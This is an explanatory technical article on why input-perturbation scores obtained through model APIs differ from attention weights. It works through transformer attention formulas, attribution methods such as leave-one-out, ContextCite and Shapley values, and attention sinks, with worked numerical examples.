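# Why input-perturbation scores from a model's API are not attention weights, and when they can say something about attention

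## What attention is, and what an API shows

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The software around it draws one piece according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017, whose characteristic operation is attention. When the network updates its representation of one place in the text, it mixes in information from earlier places. The proportions of this mix are called attention weights, and the network computes them anew for each text.

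Companies that sell access to their best models mostly keep the networks on their own machines. Customers get access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send a prompt and receive text. They can still run experiments, such as deleting a word from the prompt, sending the prompt again and recording how much the answer changed. This number is a perturbation score, or influence estimate. Colouring each word by its score produces a heat map much like those that researchers draw from attention weights.

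The research literature treats these two kinds of map separately. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) classifies methods that remove or mask parts of the input as feature attribution, and covers attention-based explanation under a separate heading. In practice people confuse the two, partly because "attend" also means "take notice" in everyday speech. Specialists have confused them too. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) notes that because attention layers explicitly weight their inputs, people often assume the weights show which words affected the model's output. Anyone who accepts that can easily make the reverse assumption and treat evidence about which words affected the output as evidence about the weights. Judging that reverse assumption requires knowing exactly what an attention weight is.

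### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a numbered position. A lookup table turns the token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. Some models add a second vector that encodes the position; others encode it later by rotating the queries and keys described below.

From there on every position carries a running vector, its residual stream, through all the layers of the network. Each component takes the stream as input, computes something, and adds the result back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of these models, gives the bookkeeping: at any layer, the stream equals the input embedding plus everything that components have added to it so far. In symbols, for position $j$ after $\ell$ layers,

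$$h_j^{\ell} = h_j^{0} + (\text{all outputs added at position } j \text{ up to layer } \ell).$$

No component erases anything outright. It can only add a vector that happens to cancel what was there.

### One attention head

Each layer contains many attention heads that work in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how each head weights the residual streams of all positions up to the current one, gathers information from them and adds the result to the current stream. The formulas below follow *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses attention to trace which inputs to a program's model call reach the output.

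Let $t$ be the position that the head is updating, the reading position, and let $i$ run over all positions up to and including $t$. The head first normalises each stream, which roughly means that it rescales the vector to a standard size, and writes the result as $\hat{h}_i$. It then multiplies by three matrices whose entries were settled in training:

$$q_t = W_Q \hat{h}_t, \qquad k_i = W_K \hat{h}_i, \qquad v_i = W_V \hat{h}_i .$$

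Here $q_t$ is the query of the reading position, $k_i$ is the key of position $i$, and $v_i$ is its value vector. Query and key both have length $d$. Their dot product, divided by $\sqrt{d}$ so that scores do not grow merely because the vectors are long, is a score for the pair. The softmax function turns the scores into shares:

$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp\left(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)} .$$

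This $a_{ti}$ is the attention weight. The head uses the weights to average the value vectors, passes the average through one more matrix, and adds the result to the stream at $t$:

$$o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i .$$

If a head can see three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last score rises from 0 to 2 and the others stay the same, the weights become about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The weight on the first position drops by more than a third, although its key and the query did not change, because each weight is a share of a fixed total and so also depends on the scores of the other positions.

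Queries and keys alone determine the weight $a_{ti}$, which is how much a head takes from each position. The content it takes depends on the value vectors and $W_O$. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) treats the query-key and value-output parts as separate circuits within the head, with separate matrices, and one can study either without the other.

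### Why "the attention on a word" is many numbers

The formula above describes one head in one layer. In full, a weight is written $a_{ti}^{\ell h}$, where $\ell$ is the layer, $h$ the head, $t$ the reading position and $i$ the source position. Asking how much attention a model gave to the word "not" in a prompt specifies only $i$ and leaves $\ell$, $h$ and $t$ open.

A single word in a prompt can have hundreds of thousands of attention weights, as an example with invented but ordinary sizes shows. Suppose a model has 40 layers of 32 heads, the prompt has 500 tokens with "not" at position 100, and the reply has 50 tokens. The model processes 549 positions to write the reply, because the last token of the reply never goes back in. The 450 positions from position 100 on can attend to "not", which gives $40 \times 32 \times 450 = 576{,}000$ attention weights on that word. Keeping only the positions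 whose next token belongs to the reply, as Xu and colleagues do, leaves 50 positions and 64,000 weights. If the model splits a word into several tokens, their weights also have to be combined. Xu and colleagues add them up over the whole span, separately for each head and reading position.

Reducing the attention weights from all heads to one number requires choosing how to combine them, and that choice can change the conclusion. If one of the 1,280 heads gives "not" a weight of 0.9 at the position where the reply begins, and every other head gives it 0.001, the maximum over heads is 0.9 and the mean is about 0.0017. Both are correct summaries of the same weights, but a reader would call the first strong attention and the second almost none. Some of the visual tools that Zhao and colleagues survey show individual heads, while others show patterns across all heads and layers. Xu and colleagues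 train a small model on the separate readings of all the heads instead of using a fixed average.

An attention weight applies to a position, and above the first layer a position holds information beyond its own word. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains that heads can cooperate when a first-layer head writes into the residual stream and a second-layer head takes that stream as input. The second-layer weight therefore applies to all the information gathered at that position.

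### From the last layer to the reply

After a layer's attention heads add their outputs to the stream, a feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to the stream at each position separately. Normalisation also acts on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* sketches a division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform features and retrieve stored facts.

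At the end of the stack the model multiplies the final stream by an unembedding matrix, which yields one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A second softmax converts the logits into probabilities, usually with an adjustable temperature $T$:

$$p(y) = \frac{\exp(L_y/T)}{\sum_z \exp(L_z/T)} .$$

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the top token has probability 0.67. At a temperature of 0.5 it has probability 0.87, and as the temperature approaches zero its probability approaches 1. The serving software then samples a token, which becomes the input at the next position.

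The model uses softmax in two places, and their outputs are easy to confuse. The final softmax gives each candidate for the next token a probability $p(y)$, whose logarithm is the log-probability. The softmax inside each attention head gives weights to positions already in the text. Some APIs return log-probabilities, but the attention weights stay on the provider's machine.

### What the main providers return in late 2026

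Commercial APIs return text, token counts, a reason for stopping and, in some cases, log-probabilities. They do not return attention weights or any other activations. The newest models also return fewer log-probabilities and give the caller less control over sampling than earlier ones.

On paper, OpenAI's API offers callers the most access and control. According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its two main endpoints, a caller can request the log-probability of each output token and up to 20 of the most likely candidates at each position, set the temperature from 0 to 2, and add a bias to the logit of any chosen token. The same page warns that support varies, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, supports neither log-probabilities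 nor a custom temperature, and has no "none" setting for reasoning. The 17 November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol does not mention log-probabilities. Support among earlier models is inconsistent. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, yet reports getting some back from GPT-5.1.

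Anthropic's responses do not appear to include log-probabilities. In Anthropic's *Messages examples*, which use an older Claude model, a response consists of content, a stop reason and token counts. The clearest statements about temperature come from intermediaries that route requests to several providers. LiteLLM documents that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the setting has no effect on Claude Sonnet 5. This is worse for an experimenter, because a script that requests temperature 0 will run without an error and sample as usual. Callers can also no longer write the first words of the answer themselves, a technique called prefilling. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists it among the requests that both models reject.

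The evidence for Google is thinner because it comes from developers' complaints on the company's forum. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash return no log-probabilities through either of Google's two services, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still does. An earlier thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, shows an error that one day began appearing on requests that had previously worked. A second user in that thread had lost the feature on a 2.5 model as well, which seems to conflict with J_Kvt's report unless the loss was temporary. Google's newer Interactions API may leave out the relevant fields altogether, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

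Several of these models produce long reasoning before the reply, but that reasoning is text and would contain no attention weights even if the API returned it in full. All three companies offer summaries of it. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer posted a complete GPT-5.2 response object in which the reasoning field is empty and the reasoning itself is present only in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, which current Claude models omit unless the caller asks for it. On several of them, including Claude Opus 5.5, the caller cannot turn the reasoning off. *Missing Gemini thought summaries* shows the same format at Google.

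None of this applies to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone with the hardware can run the model and record every quantity in the formulas above. Xu and colleagues did so for four such models. Each call took one pass through the network, or 0.12 to 0.20 seconds.

### The inference from influence to attention

Someone who has only a closed model and a heat map of perturbation scores may still reason as follows.

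1. Editing word $i$ changes the output a lot.
2. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions.
3. So the model attends strongly to word $i$.

The first premise is a measurement that the API supplies. The second is nearly right. Normalisation and feed-forward layers act on each position separately, so Xu and colleagues call attention "the only operation that moves information from one token position to another". They prove a version of this claim, which they also checked in the proof assistant Lean 4: a very small change to a stretch of the prompt can affect the output only through attention that reads that stretch.

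Attention is the only way information moves between positions, with two exceptions. The first is in hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers. These layers carry a running summary along the text, so they move information between positions without attention weights. One of the four models that Xu and colleagues tested is a hybrid. Providers of closed models seldom publish their architecture, so a caller often cannot tell whether a model is a hybrid. The second exception applies to every model that generates text. If an edit changes the first word of the reply, the new word becomes the input at the next position, so the change moves one position onward through the sampled text.

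Even apart from both exceptions, the step to the conclusion still needs an argument. An earlier word can affect the reply only if some head gives it a weight above zero. But softmax never gives exactly zero, so every head puts at least a little weight on every position available to it (for some heads, only a window of recent positions), whether or not anybody edits the word there. The conclusion has content only because of the word "strongly", and neither premise is about the size of a weight. The conclusion also refers to "the model", although the weights belong to particular heads, layers and reading positions. We still need to test whether a large change in the output goes with large weights on the edited word and, if so, which of the many thousands of weights those are.

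## What a perturbation score measures

A single pass of the network over a text fixes every attention weight, whereas a perturbation score compares the outputs of at least two passes. Write $x$ for the original prompt, $x'$ for the edited one and $S$ for a rule that turns the output into a number. The simplest score is the difference

$$S(x) - S(x').$$

The experimenter chooses the unit to edit, the edit itself, the output measure $S$, and the rule for combining the results of many edits. Two people who choose differently can draw different heat maps for the same model and prompt, and both maps can be correct.

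### The unit, the edit and the output measure

The unit perturbed can be anything from a token to a whole document, and the choice can change which part of the prompt seems to matter most. PIZZA, an open-source tool from the interpretability company Leap, scores the words of a prompt to a closed model. In Leap's example prompt, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John enters the room, and GPT-3.5 has to say in one word what John thinks is in the box. The model got this wrong, and Leap concluded from the scores that the request "Answer in 1 word" had mattered more than the contents of the box. But "apple" has the highest score of any token, 0.36, while no word of the request scores above 0.31. The scores support Leap's conclusion only if the four words of the request are added together, for a total of 0.98. Deleting the whole request at once might change the output by more or less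 than that, since the effects of separate deletions need not add up.

Small units also require more queries, because each one needs its own. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores large units such as sentences first, and splits only the most influential ones into phrases and words.

The caller can delete a unit or replace it. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". If "Palm Coast" is replaced with "Seattle", the score measures the effect of living in Palm Coast rather than Seattle. Deleting the name would measure the effect of naming a city at all. With access to the model's internals, one can also leave the text unchanged and stop the model from reading part of it. *Tokengeist*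 (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) does this by masking that part inside the attention layers. None of the APIs in the previous section allows this.

For the output measure, researchers prefer the log-probability of the original answer. If that answer consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$, the usual form is the average

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

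This measure scores the same answer for every edited prompt, so it excludes any effect that passes through a changed word in the reply. It can also be hard to compute through an API. An edited prompt may lead to different text, and the caller then needs each original token to appear among the few alternatives that the API lists.

When the API returns only text, $S$ has to compare the new answer with the old one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the term "scalarizer" for any function that turns output text into a number. Their scalarizers include the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two answers, BERTScore (a similarity measure that uses a small language model) and another model's estimate of the odds that one answer implies the other. Some of these gave scores close to those from log-probabilities. But a similarity measure responds to wording as well as content. In a diagram that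 explains the method, the original answer to a question about Beyoncé's birthplace is that she was born and raised in Houston. An edited prompt yields "She was born in Houston", which answers the question equally well but gets a similarity of only 0.4.

Scores can also be negative. Miglani and colleagues found that "Palm Coast" had a score of 1.08 for the continuation "golfing" and −0.88 for "hiking". Attention weights are never negative because they are shares of a fixed total, which perturbation scores don't have.

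### Combining many edits

Suppose that the prompt has $n$ units, and write $v(K)$ for the output measure when the prompt contains only the units in the set $K$. With $D$ for the full set, the leave-one-out score of unit $i$ is

$$v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Scoring units by removing them one at a time takes one query for the full prompt and one for each unit. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of evaluations need not grow with the length of the prompt if the output responds smoothly enough to partial removal. Their algorithm differentiates through the network and partially removes tokens inside the attention layers, so API callers cannot use it.

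A different approach removes many units at a time. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, set out to find the parts of a context that led a model to a particular statement. *AttriBoT* (2024), which uses their method as a baseline, gives the procedure:

1. Draw a random mask that keeps each source, for example each sentence, with a fixed probability.
2. Remove the other sources and run the model once to get the probability $p$ of the original response.
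3. Convert $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Repeat for many masks, then fit a linear function that predicts the log-odds from the mask.

The fitted function is the surrogate model, and its weight for a source is that source's score. The fit uses Lasso regression, which minimises

$$\sum_{k}\Big(v_k - w_0 - \sum_j w_j m_{kj}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j| .$$

Here $v_k$ is the log-odds under mask $k$, and $m_{kj}$ is 1 if that mask keeps source $j$ and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. *AttriBoT* describes the surrogate as an approximation to leave-one-out scores, but that holds in general only when the sources' effects are additive. If the keep probability is one half, a weight is a source's average effect over prompts that typically lack half the context.

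Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Applied to prompts, they average the effect of adding unit $i$ over every set of other units that could already be there:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{K \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|K|!\,(n-|K|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(K\cup\{i\}) - v(K)\big].$$

Equivalently, we can add the units to an empty prompt one by one, in random order, and credit each with the change it causes. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Twenty sentences have more than a million subsets, so in practice researchers sample orders or use Kernel SHAP, a weighted regression that approximates the same values.

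### Two ways to check the scores

The top-$k$ log-probability drop tests whether the highest-scoring units matter by removing the top $k$ together and measuring how far the average log-probability of the original answer falls. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare methods on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The paper's own method uses the results so far to choose the next subset to query. With 40 queries per question, removing the top sentence lowered the log-probability by 0.52 for that method, 0.48 for Shapley values, 0.43 for ContextCite and 0.02 for random scores. The drop for Shapley values was only 0.27 with 20 queries but 0.52 with 100, so the quality of a Shapley heat map depends heavily on the number of queries. If log-probabilities are unavailable, one can regenerate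 the answer without the top units and compare the two texts, as Pan and colleagues also did.

The linear datamodeling score tests the whole set of scores. To compute it, one draws new random subsets of the context and predicts the model's output for each by adding up the scores of the units in that subset. The datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the real outputs, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Both checks compare the scores with further outputs of the model and use no attention weights. A good result means that the scores predict what the model does when parts of the prompt are missing.

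### Redundant and complementary sentences

Suppose a user asks a model when a ferry leaves, and sentences A and B in the prompt each state that it leaves at noon. The model gives "noon" a probability of 0.9 if the prompt contains at least one of them and 0.01 if it contains neither. The log-probabilities are −0.1 and −4.6, so removing both sentences lowers the log-probability by 4.5. In a second prompt, A names the ferry and B gives that ferry's timetable. The model now needs both sentences, so the probability of "noon" is 0.9 with both and 0.01 otherwise.

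| Method | Either sentence suffices | Both sentences needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 for each | 4.5 for each |
| Linear surrogate (keep probability 0.5, no penalty) | 2.25 for each | 2.25 for each |
| Shapley value | 2.25 for each | 2.25 for each |
| Deleting both together | 4.5 | 4.5 |

When either sentence is enough to produce the answer, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, because removing one still leaves the other. A reader of the heat map would conclude that neither sentence had any influence. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the sentences can be added. The first sentence added raises the log-probability by 4.5 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 2.25. The surrogate's weight for A is the average log-probability with A minus the average without it. The log-probability is always −0.1 with A, and without A it is −0.1 or −4.6, depending on whether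 B is present, so the weight is also 2.25.

The surrogate weight and the Shapley value happen to agree because there are two sentences and the keep probability is one half. With five copies of the answer, each copy's Shapley value falls to 0.9 and its surrogate weight to 0.28. With two copies and a keep probability of 0.9, the surrogate weight is 0.45. These differences come only from the experimenter's settings, since the model behaves identically in all these calculations.

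A linear fit can also be least accurate for the full prompt, which is the one the caller cares about. In the redundant case, it predicts a log-probability of about 1.0 for that prompt, which corresponds to an impossible probability of 2.8. Fitting log-odds instead keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1, but the fit still predicts 0.98 when the true probability is 0.90.

Neither check fully exposes the problem. In the redundant case, removing only the top sentence causes no drop, no matter how good the ranking is, and removing the top two causes the full drop of 4.5. The surrogate's linear datamodeling score over the four possible subsets is 0.82 in both columns of the table, although the two prompts work in opposite ways. The linear datamodeling score is undefined for the redundant pair's leave-one-out scores because they give the same prediction for every subset.

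Pan and colleagues suggest a way to find such pairs. Their algorithm keeps a matrix of correlations between its estimates, and in one HotpotQA example the strongest entries linked sentences on the same topic. Pan and colleagues read this as a sign that one sentence can substitute for another. The evidence is thin because it is a single example and the matrix records only which sentences the algorithm kept together. The model's answers affect the matrix only by influencing which subset the algorithm chooses next. Deleting both sentences of a suspected pair is a more direct test and takes one query, but testing every pair among 77 sentences would take 2,926 queries.

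### More sources than ablations

Tang and colleagues ran ContextCite on ConFETTI, a collection of conversations in which a model calls outside tools. The median conversation has 77 sentences, and they fitted the surrogate to 64 ablations. With 77 weights to find and only 64 measurements, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, so the result depends on the penalty term, which favours sets with few large weights. Tang and colleagues call the fit "underdetermined by construction" and say this is probably why the method returned only a few non-zero weights. A zero weight in such a fit may mean that the sentence had no effect, or that the penalty assigned its effect to another sentence.

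Fewer measurements than sources can still be enough if only a few sources matter. *ContextCite* supports this assumption with 1,000 examples each from a news-summary dataset and a question-answering dataset, all answered by Llama-3-8B. Its leave-one-out test counts a source as relevant if removing it alone changes the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. The test would count both ferry sentences in the redundant prompt as irrelevant, so it may understate how many sources matter. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend five or ten queries per unit for their own linear surrogate, which would mean 385 or 770 queries for a conversation of 77 sentences.

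### A limit that more queries do not remove

Even exact scores can fail to answer the question a user has in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this for methods that are both complete and linear in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024). A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, such as an empty prompt. It is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's scores. Shapley values have both properties. They showed that if the class of models is moderately rich, as neural networks easily are, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

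The table gives a small example of the same kind of failure. Someone who sees only the Shapley values of 2.25 cannot tell whether deleting sentence A alone would ruin the answer or leave it unchanged.

The theorem shows that Shapley values can fail, not that they fail on every model or every question. The results cover particular tasks: describing how a model behaves near a given input, finding features that it relies on wrongly, and working out what a person should change to get another decision. Leave-one-out scores fall outside the theorem because they are not complete. In the redundant case, they add up to 0 instead of 4.5. Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that once the question is concrete, repeatedly evaluating the model on the relevant inputs can outperform more complex methods. For example, an API user who wants to know what happens without sentence A can delete it and run the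 model again.

### Side effects of the edit

Every edit changes more than the information the experimenter wanted to remove. Deleting "Palm" from the prompt about Dave leaves him living in "Coast, FL". Replacing the whole name with "Seattle" puts Seattle in Florida unless the state changes too, and Miglani and colleagues recommend editing such linked features together. Models have seen little text like "Coast, FL" or "Seattle, FL", so part of the score may be a reaction to how odd the text is. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, where they train a separate model to imitate a closed one. Incomplete prompts differ from those the separate model learned from, so the researchers sometimes query the closed model with incomplete prompts and train the separate model on the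 new answers.

Deleting a 20-token sentence also moves everything after it 20 positions closer to everything before it, and position affects the queries and keys. The masking that Tang and colleagues use inside the model keeps every token in place. An API user who knows the tokeniser can approximate this by replacing the sentence with text of the same token length.

Tokenisers also cause problems because they often split words. In an example from Miglani and colleagues, "spending" becomes "sp" and "ending". Removing the first token leaves a different English word, and the tokeniser may then split the edited text differently. Leap does not have the real tokenisers for closed models, so it uses the one from GPT-2, a much older model. Replacements that keep the text natural reduce these side effects but do not eliminate them. Captum, the library that Miglani and colleagues describe, can also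 draw replacements from a distribution, such as common first names, so that the result depends less on any one substitute.

### A total effect of a stated edit

A leave-one-out score is a fact about the model, provided that its description includes the edit. For example, "Deleting this sentence lowered the log-probability of the answer by 4.5" is true or false whatever happens inside the network. If the API returns sampled text, the comparison must use averages over repeated runs. Researchers call such a quantity a total effect because it includes every route by which the edit can reach the output, including all heads and layers, the feed-forward layers, and any side effects of the kind just described. Shapley values and surrogate weights average total effects over many edits, so they are also facts about the model once the averaging rule is known. None of these scores shows how much of the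 effect came through each route. Tang and colleagues say that a high ContextCite score means that the probability of the target text falls without the source, not that the model attended to it.

The word "attention" still gets attached to such scores. Tools that display attention weights require access to the model and often much extra memory, and many work only with particular architectures. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026), which Infosys researchers released in April, notes the lack of a light, model-agnostic method of "attention visualization" and proposes to fill this gap with a heat map made by removing words one at a time. The paper mostly calls the result token importance, and it states openly that the method uses neither gradients nor attention weights.

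The map does not depend on the language model either. VISTA looks up each word in GloVe, a published table of word vectors, and adds the vectors of the prompt, each 50 numbers long, into one sum $E$. Removing word $k$ gives $E - e_k$. One measure records how far the direction of the sum turns,

$$\frac{1 - \cos(E,\, E - e_k)}{2},$$

another records how much its length changes, and a third compares the word with the sum dimension by dimension. The importance score is the product of the three. At no point does the method send a prompt to a language model, although the abstract promises maps of "token-level contributions to model predictions".

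A prompt therefore gets the same map whether it goes to GPT-6 Astra or to a model from 2019, and whatever the model answers. At least in the basic version, word order doesn't affect the sum, so each word gets the same score in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Ahmed and colleagues list the underlying limits: the method treats a prompt's meaning as a sum of vectors, GloVe gives a word the same vector in every context, and the method ignores interactions between words. The scores may still be useful for quickly seeing which words carry a prompt's topic.

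Methods that make no queries when used can still depend on the model they are meant to explain. Rezaee and colleagues first collect responses from the closed model and train an imitation model on them. A smaller network then learns from the imitation to pick out the prompt sentences that influenced a chosen part of a response. They describe the result as observational attribution and leave causal claims to further work.

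## Deleting one token from a single attention head

Deleting a word from a prompt can change the outputs of heads throughout the network. The relationship between such a change and attention weights is easier to see in a single head at a single reading position, where the algebra is exact. Even there, the effect of deleting a token depends on its attention weight, its value vector and what the head copies from all the other tokens.

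### The deletion formula

Write the head's output as

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ now stands for the value vector after multiplication by $W_O$. Suppose that token $i$ disappears while the query and the other tokens' keys and values stay the same. The softmax loses one term from its denominator. The remaining weights, which added up to $1 - a_i$, must add up to 1 again, so each of them grows by a factor of $1/(1-a_i)$. The new output is

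$$o' = \frac{o - a_i v_i}{1 - a_i},$$

and subtracting it from the old one gives the deletion effect:

$$o - o' = \frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(v_i - o).$$

The first factor depends only on the attention weight. It is about 0.05 for a weight of 0.05, 1 for a weight of 0.5 and 9 for a weight of 0.9, and it grows without limit as the weight approaches 1. The second factor is the difference between the token's value and the head's output. If the two are equal, deleting the token has no effect, however large its weight, because the remaining tokens produce the same average. This happens, for example, when a head divides its attention between the two redundant ferry sentences and copies the same vector from each.

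Suppose a head attends to three tokens with weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. For simplicity, their values are the single numbers 3, 1 and 13. The output is $2.10 + 0.25 + 0.65 = 3$.

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Output after deletion | Deletion effect | Contribution $a_i v_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 2.10 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1 | 3.67 | −0.67 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.05 | 13 | 2.47 | +0.53 | 0.65 |

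The first token gets 70% of the attention, but deleting it has no effect on the output. Deleting the third token, which gets 5%, lowers the output by 0.53. A heat map of deletion effects would leave the first token blank and colour the other two.

The last column shows how far the output falls if someone with internal access removes one token's contribution and leaves the other weights unchanged. This gives yet another ranking, with the third token above the second. Adding the same amount to every value can change this ranking, but it doesn't change any of the three deletion effects. If every value were 10 higher, for example, the contributions would be 9.10, 2.75 and 1.15, which puts the second token back above the third.

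### Solving for the weight

The old output is a mixture of the token's value and the output without it, $o = a_i v_i + (1-a_i)\,o'$. Anyone who knew all three quantities could therefore calculate the weight:

$$a_i = \frac{o - o'}{v_i - o'} .$$

For vectors, the weight is the length of the numerator divided by the length of the denominator. For the second token, the formula gives $(3 - 3.67)/(1 - 3.67) = 0.25$, the correct weight. For the first token, the result is zero divided by zero, so deleting that token gives no information about its weight, even when its value is known.

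An API caller does not have the value vectors and cannot use deletion effects in their place. Suppose a second head has weights 0.36, 0.40 and 0.24 and values 3, 2 and 4.67. Like the first head, it outputs 3 and has deletion effects of 0, −0.67 and +0.53, but its largest weight is on the second token. So even exact leave-one-out scores for every token, together with the output, do not determine which token the head attends to most. Deleting two tokens at a time would distinguish these two heads, because the output would then equal the value of the remaining token.

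### Replacing a token instead

A replacement word brings its own key as well as its own value. If it raises the position's score by $\delta$, the weight changes from $a_i$ to

$$\frac{a_i e^{\delta}}{1 - a_i + a_i e^{\delta}} .$$

Suppose we replace the second token with one that has the same value, 1, but a score 1.1 higher. The weight on that position doubles to 0.50, the other two weights fall to 0.47 and 0.03, and the output drops from 3 to 2.33. The head copies the same content from that position, but more of it. An experimenter who replaced the token to measure how much attention it received would have changed the weights they were trying to measure.

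### Multiplying weights by values

Researchers who can read a model's internals have several ways to correct attention weights for the content that a head copies. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted value vector, $\lVert a_i v_i \rVert$, instead of the weight alone. The last column of the table shows this norm-based score for the example.

A long vector can still add little if other vectors cancel it. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore include its direction too:

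$$c_i = a_i\,\frac{\lVert v_i\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\cos(v_i, o).$$

The contribution weights of one head add up to 1, and a negative one means that the token pulls against the output. For the three tokens above, they are 0.70, 0.08 and 0.22. They also give a simple reading of the deletion formula. Measured along the direction of $o$, and as a fraction of its length, the deletion effect is

$$\frac{c_i - a_i}{1 - a_i}.$$

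The effect in that direction is positive only if a token's share of the output exceeds its share of the attention. The first token supplies 70% of the output and receives 70% of the attention, so its effect is zero.

Cunningham and Cirone compared contribution weights with raw attention weights and two norm-based scores on four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Contribution weights were best at picking out the tokens that mattered, and raw attention weights were worst. The test somewhat favours contribution weights, because they correspond to zeroing a value without rescaling the other weights. The main comparison also excludes attention sinks, whose removal would have counted heavily against the other scores.

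How well an attention weight predicts a token's contribution depends on the token's position. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained about 45% of the variance in contribution weights for tokens after the first, but only 8% for the first token. Including the direction of the value vector raised the figure for later tokens to 83%.

### Attention sinks

In many heads, the first token is an attention sink, a position that receives much attention even though its content is not relevant to the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the first token's weight, averaged over reading positions in a 64-token text, exceeds 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this threshold on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens.

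The first token's key points in much the same direction as the queries of most other tokens, so it gets a high score from nearly all of them. Gu and colleagues trace this at least partly to the softmax, which forces the weights to add up to 1, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. When they trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which scores each position separately without normalising, no sinks appeared.

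Sinks also have short value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured them in five models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. The median sink value vector was 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as a typical value vector in the same head.

Removing only the contribution of a sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value close to zero barely changes the head's output. But the sink's large weight also keeps the other tokens' weights small. Deleting the sink makes the softmax scale those weights up, so the formula gives an effect of about $-9o$, and the head's output becomes about ten times as large.

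API callers will rarely see this effect, because the main sink is usually in text they did not write. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that the main sink in ten vision-language models was the first token, a newline in the system prompt or a marker that opens a turn, depending on the underlying language model. If a caller did manage to delete the first token, the next one would probably become the sink, since Gu and colleagues found sinks at the start of random text too.

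Sinks inside images are a cleaner example of high attention with little effect. A vision-language model turns an image into hundreds or thousands of tokens. Zhang and colleagues call an image token a visual sink if it lies outside the object that the question asks about and receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if the question's attention to the image were spread evenly across the image tokens. They studied four models that had strong visual sinks and could attend to the whole prompt in every layer. At the layer where the sinks were strongest, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, but the length of their combined contribution was only 3% to 16% of the length of the head's output. Their value vectors were less than a tenth of the usual length and pointed in roughly the same direction as the text sink's.

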